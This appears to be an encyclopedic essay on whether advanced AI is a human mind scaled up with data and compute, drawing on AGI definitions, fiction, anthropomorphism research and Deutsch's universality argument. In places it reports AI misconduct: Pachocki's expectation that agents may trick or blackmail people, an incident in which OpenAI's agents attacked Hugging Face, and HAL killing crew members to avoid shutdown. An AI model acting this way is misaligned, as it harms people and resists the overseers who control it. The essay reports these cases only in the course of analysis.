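# Is advanced AI a human mind with more data and computing power?

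## What the claim says

The scaled-up-human view is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is, or will be, a human mind with more data and computing power. People usually picture a computer that thinks like a person, but faster and with far more facts available, and seldom state the view as a thesis.

The picture has a hopeful version and a frightening one, both described in a Slate article, *Robots Aren't Out to Get You. You Should Be Terrified of Them Anyway*. In the hopeful version, a sufficiently intelligent machine comes to know and care about human values of its own accord. In the frightening one, it wants to wipe people out, from revenge or a desire to survive. Either way, the machine has the sort of motives a person might have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, complained in CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*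 that people imagine such machines as "particularly clever math nerds". Yet his own short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009) shares part of the picture. It suggested that human brain power is the main limit on the pace of civilisation, which treats intelligence as a quantity that one could simply have more of.

The picture runs four claims together, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones:

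- All minds, from a mouse's to a machine's, sit somewhere on a single line from less to more intelligent (the one-scale claim).
- Machine thinking works as human thinking does (the mechanism claim).
- More data and more compute, meaning more calculation, are what make a system more capable (the growth claim).
- The result is a single agent with a self and with drives like a person's, such as ambition, resentment or a wish to go on living (the agency claim).

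### How a language model is made

Most current general AI systems are built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Developers start with random parameters and feed the network a stretch of text, such as part of a web page. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

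This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text. If someone types in a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from human raters, from another AI that checks the response against written principles, or from a test of whether a maths answer is right or a program runs. Reinforcement learning with such tests has produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Post-training also shapes the persona, the helpful character users talk to.

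Data is the training material, which is mostly text that people wrote, along with code, images and a growing share of text that other models generated. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the finished model also takes compute, and a reasoning model can use more of it on a hard question by writing a longer chain of thought.

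Children do not learn to talk this way, but that alone does not refute the mechanism claim, since very different learning processes could in principle produce similar ways of thinking.

### The human being as the measure

The standard definitions of advanced AI all compare machines with people, which may be partly why the claim seems like common sense. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes this definition and the argument that made it famous. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

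Good's definition doesn't specify how the machine would work, but he had a view on that. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. He expected the machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought that man would probably build it "in his own image". He declined to guess about the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design. So he held something like the mechanism claim, but only as a forecast about the first machine.

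The widely used term "superintelligence" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it, as quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in practically every field that people care about. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually ranked below superintelligence, and most authors define it as AI at about human level on most cognitive tasks.

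The term "human level" leaves open which humans are meant. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test batteries psychologists use on people and turns the results into a score from 0 to 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and a large sample of people, then reporting the share of people a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from DeepMind, sets a bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) as well, and a very high one.

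| Term | Who uses it | The human yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good | The cleverest person, at every intellectual activity |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom's 2014 book | Humans in general, in virtually all domains of interest |
| AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult |
| Progress toward AGI | Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
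| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | The median person, on most cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem |

Genewein and colleagues admit that a standard based on human ability changes over time, because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. To keep the standard fixed, they allow their hypothetical experts only the technology of 2010.

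Someone can accept any of these definitions without believing that advanced AI is a scaled-up human mind, just as engineers can rate engines in horsepower without believing that engines work like horses. Burnell and colleagues say explicitly that their framework covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They also say that a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, need separate tests.

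The claim that all agents fall on a single scale of intelligence does not require measuring them against humans. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that places every agent on one continuum by averaging its performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. They add that real systems may have uneven abilities when compared with people task by task.

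### An example: growth without likeness

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, accepts one of the four claims almost without reservation and is wary of the rest. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published in September, Pachocki (2026) writes that progress in machine intelligence "is driven by increasing computational power". New algorithms have mattered too, but he sees them "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling" and notes that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. He describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and then study the product, much as neuroscientists study a brain.

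Pachocki concludes that advanced AI is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", whereas the popular picture suggests a larger version of ourselves. He argues that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them, and that its capability gets harder to judge as it surpasses people in more respects. He also warns against assuming that it holds human principles by default, or that it extends principles to new situations as a person would, because it comes from "a fundamentally different process". He does expect some future agents to pursue objectives of their own and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people, but he gives no reason to think that those objectives would be a person's.

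Pachocki also writes of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", which suggests that intelligence lies on a single scale, though perhaps he means only that they will be ahead in most of the respects that matter. The different process he describes is how the system is produced, which is only indirect evidence about how the finished system thinks. He offers no measurements on compute, only the experience of a company that staked its research programme on scaling from about 2017. His essay is good evidence that an expert can hold these positions together without contradiction, but much weaker evidence that they are true.

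### Why the four claims are independent

Pachocki's combination is possible because none of the four claims follows from the other three. For each claim, one can imagine a case in which it is false and the others are true.

Suppose a machine thinks by human methods, has human drives and improves with data and compute, but only some of its abilities improve. It might outdo every mathematician yet be unable to plan a dinner. Nobody could then say whether it is more or less intelligent than a human without first stipulating how to weigh different abilities, so the one-scale claim would fail. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to people who present a milder form of the same problem, such as those who can name the weekday of any date across centuries but have marked difficulties elsewhere.

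The mechanism claim fails if a machine reaches its answers by steps that no brain goes through, even if it ranks above people on an agreed scale, got there through compute, and has a person's ambitions and grudges. The growth claim fails if engineers come to understand the brain and write a better design that needs no more data or compute than the old one. Good expected something close to this in 1965. The agency claim fails if a machine reasons as people do, only better, but wants nothing, or wants something that no person would want.

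Writers on AI risk have separated claims in this way for years. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that an intelligence explosion is possible without assuming that the machines would be conscious or have humanlike intentions. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, worried about machines vastly more able than humans because such machines "may not share our values". When a critic attributed fears about AI to a false analogy with human nature, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replied that many experts worry for the opposite reason, that a superintelligence might have a cognitive architecture entirely different from ours. The critic assumed that the fear depended on the agency claim, which the people he was criticising had already given up.

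These claims are independent only if they are worded carefully. The growth claim has to be about capability at particular tasks, because the idea that data and compute move a system *up* presupposes a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence, which require a single quantity to plot. The mechanism claim has to be about how a system solves problems. If it also covered how a system comes to want things, it would include most of the agency claim.

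Evidence about one claim can still bear on another. For example, learning that a machine solves problems exactly as people do would be a reason to be more confident that its strengths and weaknesses resemble theirs.

### What would count as evidence

The one-scale claim would be well supported if abilities rose and fell together, so that one number, taken from some tasks, predicted how people, animals and machines would do on quite different ones. It would be weakened if their ranking changed with the weight given to each task. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model since overtaken, show how weighting can change a result. GPT-5 got 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its score rises to 63% if memory storage is left out and falls to 52% if mathematics is. A single result is weak evidence either way. Chilson and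 Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ score does not show that it has it.

Right answers are poor evidence for the mechanism claim, because many different processes can give the same answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a system outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Only inward familiarity would establish the claim. Researchers can test for inward familiarity by checking whether a system finds the same problems hard and makes the same mistakes as people, and by examining its internal activity. A system that matched human scores while relying on features people cannot perceive would count against the claim.

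Testing the growth claim requires comparisons that hold the method fixed while data and compute vary. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data, come from such experiments. Historical trends are harder to interpret because methods improved while data and compute grew. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Measured in doublings, algorithms account for a little under half of that growth. Citing effective compute as evidence for growth by data and compute alone therefore miscounts algorithmic improvements, made by people and lately also by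 machines, as hardware.

The agency claim is probably the easiest to get wrong. A model that types "I am afraid of being switched off" gives almost no evidence of fear, because its training text is full of real and fictional people expressing such fears. Goals that stayed the same across conversations, personas and copies of a model would be better evidence of an agent with a self. To be evidence of drives like a person's, those goals would also have to be recognisably human and not supplied by the instructions or the training. Harmful behaviour is not enough. Pachocki mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating human beings but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had been taught. That combination would be odd in a person, though people do compartmentalise, and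 uneven training could explain it just as well.

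## Where the picture comes from in fiction and everyday psychology

Storytellers gave artificial beings minds long before anyone built a computer. The oldest known example is in Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, in which Hephaestus, the god of smithing, has golden maidservants with intelligence, voices and strength. Homer doesn't mention them wanting anything for themselves, but artificial beings in modern fiction usually do, and they tend to want things a person might want.

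### Made beings with human motives

The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is almost literally a scaled-up human. Victor Frankenstein builds him about eight feet tall because small parts would slow the work down. He is stronger and hardier than a man, and he learns to speak by spying on a family. He is flesh rather than machinery, as Interalia Magazine's *AI and the idea of the human* points out. His desire for a mate is central to the plot, and when Victor refuses to finish making one, the creature takes revenge on the people Victor loves.

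Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". His robots are living workers whose designer started from the human being and left out whatever a worker doesn't need, such as a taste for music. They have excellent memories but no original ideas. They revolt after a scientist at the factory makes some of them more like people. The scientist also gave one of their leaders a larger brain than the other robots have. This leader announces that he wants to be a master himself, so he combines extra intelligence with a human ambition.

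HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a calm voice and no body apart from the ship. It kills most of the crew when they plan to disconnect it, and says it is afraid as the last astronaut shuts it down. In his novel, Arthur C. Clarke attributes the breakdown to a conflict between HAL's orders to keep a secret and its basic purpose of reporting accurately. This makes the breakdown more like an engineering fault, though Clarke still compares HAL to a neurotic.

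Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), tries to exterminate humanity, and Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, manipulates a man to escape her captor. *Fiction meets fact*, by Endres and Frieß, describes human-like emotions and intentions as common in the AI of recent films and series.

Hollywood also has a colder type of AI character. In *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator*, an excerpt from a book about raising AI as one raises children, De Kai (2025) describes machines that speak in a monotone, follow strict logic and understand neither emotion nor context. His examples include Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. But even this type is based on a human being with something taken away, and Data spends much of the series trying to become more human.

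### Minds that stay strange

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem worked against this tradition. In *Solaris* (1961), an ocean covering a planet seems to be intelligent. Generations of scientists have filled libraries with descriptions of the shapes it forms, without agreeing on what any of them mean. When a crew stationed above it bombards it with X-rays, it sends them living copies of people from their memories, and nobody finds out whether this is a gift, an experiment or a reflex. The ocean is not a machine, but the novel is probably the best-known attempt to portray a mind that human psychology does not help anyone understand.

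Lem's *Golem XIV* applies the idea to a computer. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, the American military builds it to plan wars, but it stops cooperating because it considers war illogical. It then lectures to scientists on the shortcomings of human beings, explains that it has no personality except the one it puts on for their benefit, and eventually falls silent. Lem drops the agency claim but keeps something like the one-scale claim. His computer describes intelligence as a series of levels with wide gaps between them, and places humans near the bottom.

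Some other well-known fictional machines have no human body. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report from four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, lists several, including the worshipped global machine in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, the mainframe in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, and the Minds that run society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. But a fictional machine without a human body can still have a thoroughly human mind. Heinlein's mainframe, for example, makes friends and plays practical jokes.

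People often contrast Western and Japanese portrayals of AI. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts aggressive Western figures like the Terminator with the robots of Japanese fiction that are friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. These characters differ in temperament, but Doraemon is at least as human as the Terminator, because he talks, worries and gets scared.

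### Surveys of the fiction

A handful of famous titles can support almost any generalisation, so a few researchers have looked at larger samples. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear. For instance, people hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity in the process, and they hope for power over others but fear that the power will turn on them. In Cave and Dihal's account, who has control decides whether a story expresses the hope or the fear.

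The same two researchers and a colleague at the BBC then surveyed 1,078 members of the British public about the eight ideas (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, *Scary Robots*). They used an online panel and weighted the answers to match the UK population. The table shows the share of respondents who had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, and the share who rated its likelihood 8 or more out of 10.

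| Hope or fear | The idea, shortened | Had heard it | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI medicine might let people live forever | 19% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhancement might make people more machine than human | 13% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers might do more everyday tasks | 53% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Machines might replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% |
| Gratification | AI might become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% |
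| Alienation | People might prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons might strengthen the military | 30% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers might become more powerful than people | 44% | 30% |

Most of these ideas do not require a human-like machine. A system could discover drugs, take over jobs or guide missiles without thinking or wanting things as a person does. Even the survey's wording of the uprising item refers only to power, not motives. The perfect friend is the clearest exception. The 300 works therefore show what people hope and fear from AI, but they are much weaker evidence of what sort of mind people imagine it having.

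Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, looked at the characters themselves. Working with seven experts from the Japanese association of science fiction writers, they chose 115 AI characters from works published between 1912 and 2019. Of these, 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States, and 93 first appeared in novels. The researchers scored each character from 0 to 1 on traits such as consciousness, language, learning, human shape and connection to a network. They then used a clustering method, which groups characters with similar scores, and got four types:

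- Human type (46 characters), such as Astro Boy: conscious, talkative and shaped like a person.
- Buddy type (26), such as HAL: conscious, but usually a vehicle or a piece of equipment that works alongside people.
- Infrastructure type (25), such as Skynet: highly networked and very general in ability. All of them date from 1970 or later.
- Machine type (18): narrow devices with almost no language or consciousness.

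The human type makes up 40% of the sample, but three of the four types have average consciousness scores above 0.8, and they account for 97 of the 115 characters. Fictional AI usually has a conscious mind, although it often lacks a human body.

Osawa and colleagues also found that learning ability, generality and network connection were associated with higher intelligence and slightly less "humanity", their label for closeness to human society. This is some evidence against the idea that writers simply scale up a human being, but the two main dimensions of the statistical summary behind it captured only 43% of the variation.

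The experts chose characters for diversity, influence and uniqueness, and where several were alike they took the original, so the 40% doesn't estimate how common human-like machines are in fiction. That rule probably removes many human-like robots, because those have had the most imitators. The traits also don't measure whether a character's motives are human, so a murderous computer that says it is afraid can be placed in the group called "buddy".

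### Why stories favour human-like machines

The Royal Society offers three explanations. First, people, at least in the West, regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they model other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, on themselves. Second, writers often imagine machines in jobs that humans do. C-3PO in *Star Wars* works as a translator and diplomat, so it seems natural for him to look like a metal person. Third, drama needs characters, and film and television in particular need bodies on screen. Audiences easily follow a robot if a human actor plays it and it wants to escape or find out who it is.

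The last explanation seems the strongest, because it would hold whatever real machines were like. A scriptwriter who knew that advanced AI would have no feelings would still find it hard to make a two-hour film about one. *Solaris* avoids this problem by focusing on the human crew.

In a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal also argues that hope and fear about AI come together because people's hopes require them to project human-like qualities onto machines, and the same qualities would give a machine the autonomy to refuse. For example, a machine that had no choice about listening would hardly be a friend. The argument works well for companions and servants, but less well for the hope of longer lives, because a program that designs drugs can fulfil that hope without being able to refuse anything.

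Many robot stories are about people rather than robots. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a film in which a man learns to overcome his prejudice against robot slaves, and interprets it as a story about how people treat other people. On this view, such films cause problems only when viewers take them literally. Osawa and colleagues likewise interpret the robots in *R.U.R.* as a reflection of slave labour and racial discrimination.

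Content analysis can't show whether viewers take these stories literally, because it records only what is in the stories. Surveys about fiction don't settle it either. In a German poll described in Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*, 76% of people aged 16 and over named the Terminator when asked which intelligent machines they knew from films, books or comics, but this shows only that they had heard of it. When Cave and colleagues asked their British respondents to describe AI to a friend, in a question that didn't mention fiction, only 14 of the 622 who answered brought up any, and six of those named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. A quarter described AI as robots, which may reflect the influence of films, but factory robots and robot vacuum cleaners could explain some of that too.

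Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each of about 300 people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then had them talk to it. People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy and more empathetic, though every group used the same underlying system. A short description can therefore change how people see a machine, but the experiment doesn't show whether a film they saw ten years ago has the same effect.

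### How little it takes to see a mind

People see minds in things even without a story to prompt them. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others saw living beings, mostly people, and many told a story in which the large triangle is a bully who fights the small triangle and chases the disc.

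The shapes in the film had no faces or voices, but two psychologists had planned their movements. The students were responding to a real human plan, but it belonged to the film-makers rather than the shapes. Something similar may be true of people who sense a mind behind a chatbot's sentences, since people wrote so much of its training text.

Language is an even stronger cue than movement. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a stock reply, so that "It seems that you hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no keyword, it used a phrase such as "Please go on". In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976),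 Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with ELIZA, although she had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was. This is an anecdote about one person, but it shows that someone can want privacy with a program while knowing what it is.

The most influential theory of when people do this comes from Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*. Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental features to something that is not human, and they explain it by one cognitive factor and two motives:

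- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know far more about human minds than about any other kind, so they start from that knowledge and correct it only if they have something better. Anything that makes a thing seem more like a person, such as a face or speech, brings the knowledge to mind more readily.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand and predict what is around them, and human motives offer a ready explanation. A laptop that crashes at random is more likely to seem spiteful than one that works.
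- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and those who lack it are more inclined to find it in things. In a small later study, Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people attributed more mind to gadgets, including an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its owner.

A chatbot scores highly on all of these. It uses language fluently, its replies are hard to predict, and it is available at any hour. The theory also suggests why expertise, which gives people other knowledge to draw on, might protect them, though not completely. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, worked on the chatbot LaMDA and still declared in 2022 that it was conscious and had feelings.

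Few people go that far, but many don't rule it out. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two thirds rated it above the lowest score, and people who used it more tended to rate it higher. The two thirds include people who were merely unsure, so the result doesn't show that most people think ChatGPT is conscious. Using ChatGPT more may lead people to rate it higher, or people who find it person-like may choose to use it more.

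### Why intelligence brings consciousness along with it

A belief that AI is conscious often accompanies the agency claim, though it is not one of the four claims, because people find it hard to imagine a machine that resents them and feels nothing. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, tries to explain why people associate consciousness with intelligence. He takes intelligence to be mainly about doing, the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and consciousness to be mainly about being, that there is something it is like to be the creature. The two go together in humans, but that does not show that they must go together elsewhere.

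Seth blames three biases for this picture. Anthropocentrism is treating the human case as the definition rather than as one example. Human exceptionalism is putting our species at the top of every ranking. Anthropomorphism is projecting human qualities onto things that resemble us only superficially. Together they lead people to reason that a machine that shows one supposedly human ability, especially language, probably has the other human qualities too.

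Seth's best illustration is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. He considers its underlying workings rather similar to a language model's, yet as far as he knows, nobody has claimed that it is conscious. He thinks this is because it doesn't trigger the same psychological responses. The comparison is suggestive, but it is not a controlled experiment, because chatbots also have a much wider range of abilities than AlphaFold. Someone who thought that breadth was a sign of consciousness could accept that people react differently to the two systems without admitting to any bias.

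Seth also objects to saying that a language model "hallucinates" when it states falsehoods, because a hallucination is a kind of experience. He would prefer "confabulates", which describes what people do (make things up without realising it) rather than what they feel.

The biases he describes also help to explain the rest of the scaled-up-human view, although he does not set out to explain it. Treating humans as the definition of intelligence makes the mechanism claim feel natural. He connects exceptionalism with the medieval *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, which runs from the lower animals through humans to angels and God. A superintelligence fits easily on this ladder, one rung above us.

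### What people say AI is, and how they treat it

Most people don't describe AI as a sort of person, which suggests that these habits of mind are not all that matters. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month, in twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like". Each monthly sample matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. After removing answers that looked as though ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They grouped similar ones by computer, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

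The most common types of answer are a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together make up nearly a third of the answers. Teachers (3%), friends (2%) and thieves (0.5%) are rare.

A few answers come very close to the scaled-up-human view. One person called AI "a computerized evolution of the human mind". Another described a human brain without emotions or unnecessary or distracting information. A third thought of a deity with access to more data than humans have but without their empathy. Much like Čapek's robot designer, these people imagine a human mind with some things added and others removed.

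The share of metaphors that liken AI to a person rose by 34% in relative terms over the period. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a language model that estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher". Metaphors also became warmer, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common.

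This is weak evidence of growing support for the scaled-up-human view, because the measure fits that view poorly. "AI is a brain" is a very direct statement of the mechanism claim, but it would probably not count as human-like, since people don't call a brain "he". The brain metaphor showed no significant change in frequency. People did increasingly describe AI by the social roles it plays, but that may only reflect that companies were selling more chatbots as assistants. The samples also consisted of different people each month, and the data end in August 2024, before reasoning models and agents were in wide use.

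People who compare AI to a genie don't necessarily believe it is like one in every respect. When Cave and colleagues asked British respondents for a description of AI instead of a metaphor, the answers were more literal, and 42% described AI as computers doing things like learning, thinking or making decisions. Someone could give that description whether or not they accept the mechanism claim.

Cheng and colleagues note that people may treat computers as social beings without realising that they see them that way. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested this in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999). Participants had a lesson from a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used paper or a different machine, as if they did not want to hurt its feelings. Afterwards they denied that they would do this.

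A survey that asks whether AI is like a person will miss some of the people who act as if it were. But it is also easy to read too much into behavior. People say "please" to chatbots, swear at printers and name their cars, and these habits don't by themselves show that they believe those things can think.

### Does the origin count against the picture?

The scaled-up-human view is convenient for storytellers and suits people's tendency to see minds even in moving triangles, but this does not make it false. Atomic bombs were possible even though the physicist Leo Szilard first came across them in a novel. He read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* about a year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

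Critics of AI risk sometimes point to its roots in fiction. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, writes of the "fictional origins" of AI as an existential risk and argues that literal readings of fiction do damage in the real world. This may be partly right as history, but it would be a reason to dismiss the risk only if people who worry about AI had no grounds apart from the stories. Good's argument about machines that design better machines, for example, can be assessed without any knowledge of the fiction.

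Science has also influenced fiction. Good himself advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and Heffernan describes Kubrick as "seduced by a narrative spun by AI scientists". *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in computing papers and found that most were neutral or utopian, so fiction's influence on science seems fairly harmless.

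If people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, their holding it is hardly evidence for it. Scriptwriters would still write human-like machines however the real ones turned out, and lonely people would still find company in alarm clocks. So the popularity of the scaled-up-human view should count for very little, as should the vivid impression, while talking to a chatbot, that somebody is there. But this isn't a reason to reject the view. Seth seems to accept this, since he calls the biases only a first step and argues separately that brains are not computers.

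People who reject the picture have biases too. Belief in human exceptionalism can make them too quick to deny that a machine resembles us. De Kai thinks this explains the appeal of the cold Hollywood robot, which lets people feel special. He argues that today's systems are much more like us than we want to think, because they learn by copying examples, as children do. This is weak support for such a strong conclusion, since spam filters also learn from examples. But he is right that people's wish to be special is not evidence about machines.

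Calling a description anthropomorphic does not refute it either. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find anthropomorphic language in official definitions of AI agents, such as a statement from Britain's data protection regulator that agents "plan, reason, take actions and learn". They object that a language model does not reason and only performs probabilistic inference. But this assumes that probabilistic inference cannot amount to reasoning, which is the point in dispute.

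The picture's origin in fiction might even count slightly in its favour. Language models learn their personas from text that people wrote, including stories about robots, so some models may behave like fictional robots because those stories were in their training data.

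## Arguments that machine minds will be faster and larger human minds

Some people hold a version of the scaled-up-human view for reasons unrelated to fiction. Their most ambitious argument comes from the theory of computation. If it worked, we would know a good deal about advanced AI before anyone had built any.

### One machine that can imitate any other

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works like a clerk doing sums on squared paper. It has a long tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table of rules determines, for each state and symbol, what to write in the square, which way to move and which state to enter next. To add one to a binary number, for example, the head starts at the right-hand end. It turns each 1 it meets into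 a 0 and moves left, then turns the first 0 or blank into a 1 and stops.

A machine like this does only one job. But its table of rules is a list of symbols, so it can be written on a tape too. Turing designed a single universal machine that reads the description of any other machine from its tape and carries out the steps that machine would have taken. A laptop is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, which is why it can run a spreadsheet or a flight simulator. One universal machine can imitate another with an interpreter program of fixed size, as Genewein and colleagues note, though the imitation may be much slower than the original.

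### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, uses this result to argue that AGI could not be superior to people in kind. He assumes that all thinking is computation. A human brain can carry out a universal set of basic operations, so in principle it can run any program that another computer can. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", subject only to limits of speed and memory. People can use technology to increase both, as they have since inventing writing. Deutsch therefore dismisses the worry that AGIs might be to us as we are to insects.

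Deutsch has a separate argument about software, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He believes there is no other way to create them, so any thinking machine would have to do it in "fundamentally the same way" as we do. He would call such a machine a person, and he describes people as universal explainers, meaning that no explanation is permanently beyond them.

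In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel prompted Deutsch to extend this to feelings. If a special part of the brain is responsible for falling in love, it is connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that calculated the same signals could replace it. Deutsch thinks that a person born without that part could fall in love with the help of such a device.

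On this account, an AGI could differ from humans only in its speed, its memory and what it had learned. This is probably the closest anyone has come to proving that advanced AI is a human mind with more data and computing power.

### From computing anything to thinking alike

Most scientists accept that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Some disagree, including the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce. But even if Penrose is wrong, universality is only about which programs a machine *can* run. A laptop can run a chess engine that examines millions of positions a second, and it could also run a simulation of a grandmaster who examines a handful. If AGIs and brains are both universal, an AGI could think like a person, but it could also run a program that works unlike any human mind, so universality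 alone neither supports nor undermines the mechanism claim.

A person can also compute something without understanding it. Running a language model with 100 billion parameters takes roughly 200 billion operations per token. Someone doing one operation a second by hand would need more than 6,000 years to work out a single token. They would then know which token the model produces but not why, and working faster would not change that.

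So the claim that AGIs would think as we do depends on Popper's theory of knowledge rather than Turing's theory of computation. Even if Deutsch is right that all explanation comes from guesswork and criticism, that description is general enough to cover very different minds. Variation and natural selection produced both oak trees and octopuses, which differ in far more than speed. Similarly, one thinker might make a few guesses a day in English, while another made millions at once in a notation that no human could read.

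Deutsch isn't obviously right, either. He rejects Bayesian updating (adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in) as an account of thinking, because it is only a way to choose among guesses one already has. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical agent called AIXI that avoids this objection. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones higher probabilities, so it never has to invent a hypothesis. Provably, no other agent does better on average across all those possible surroundings, weighted by simplicity. However, no computer can run AIXI, and the existing approximations are impractical. Deutsch can still reply that any thinker with finite resources has to come up with its own ideas.

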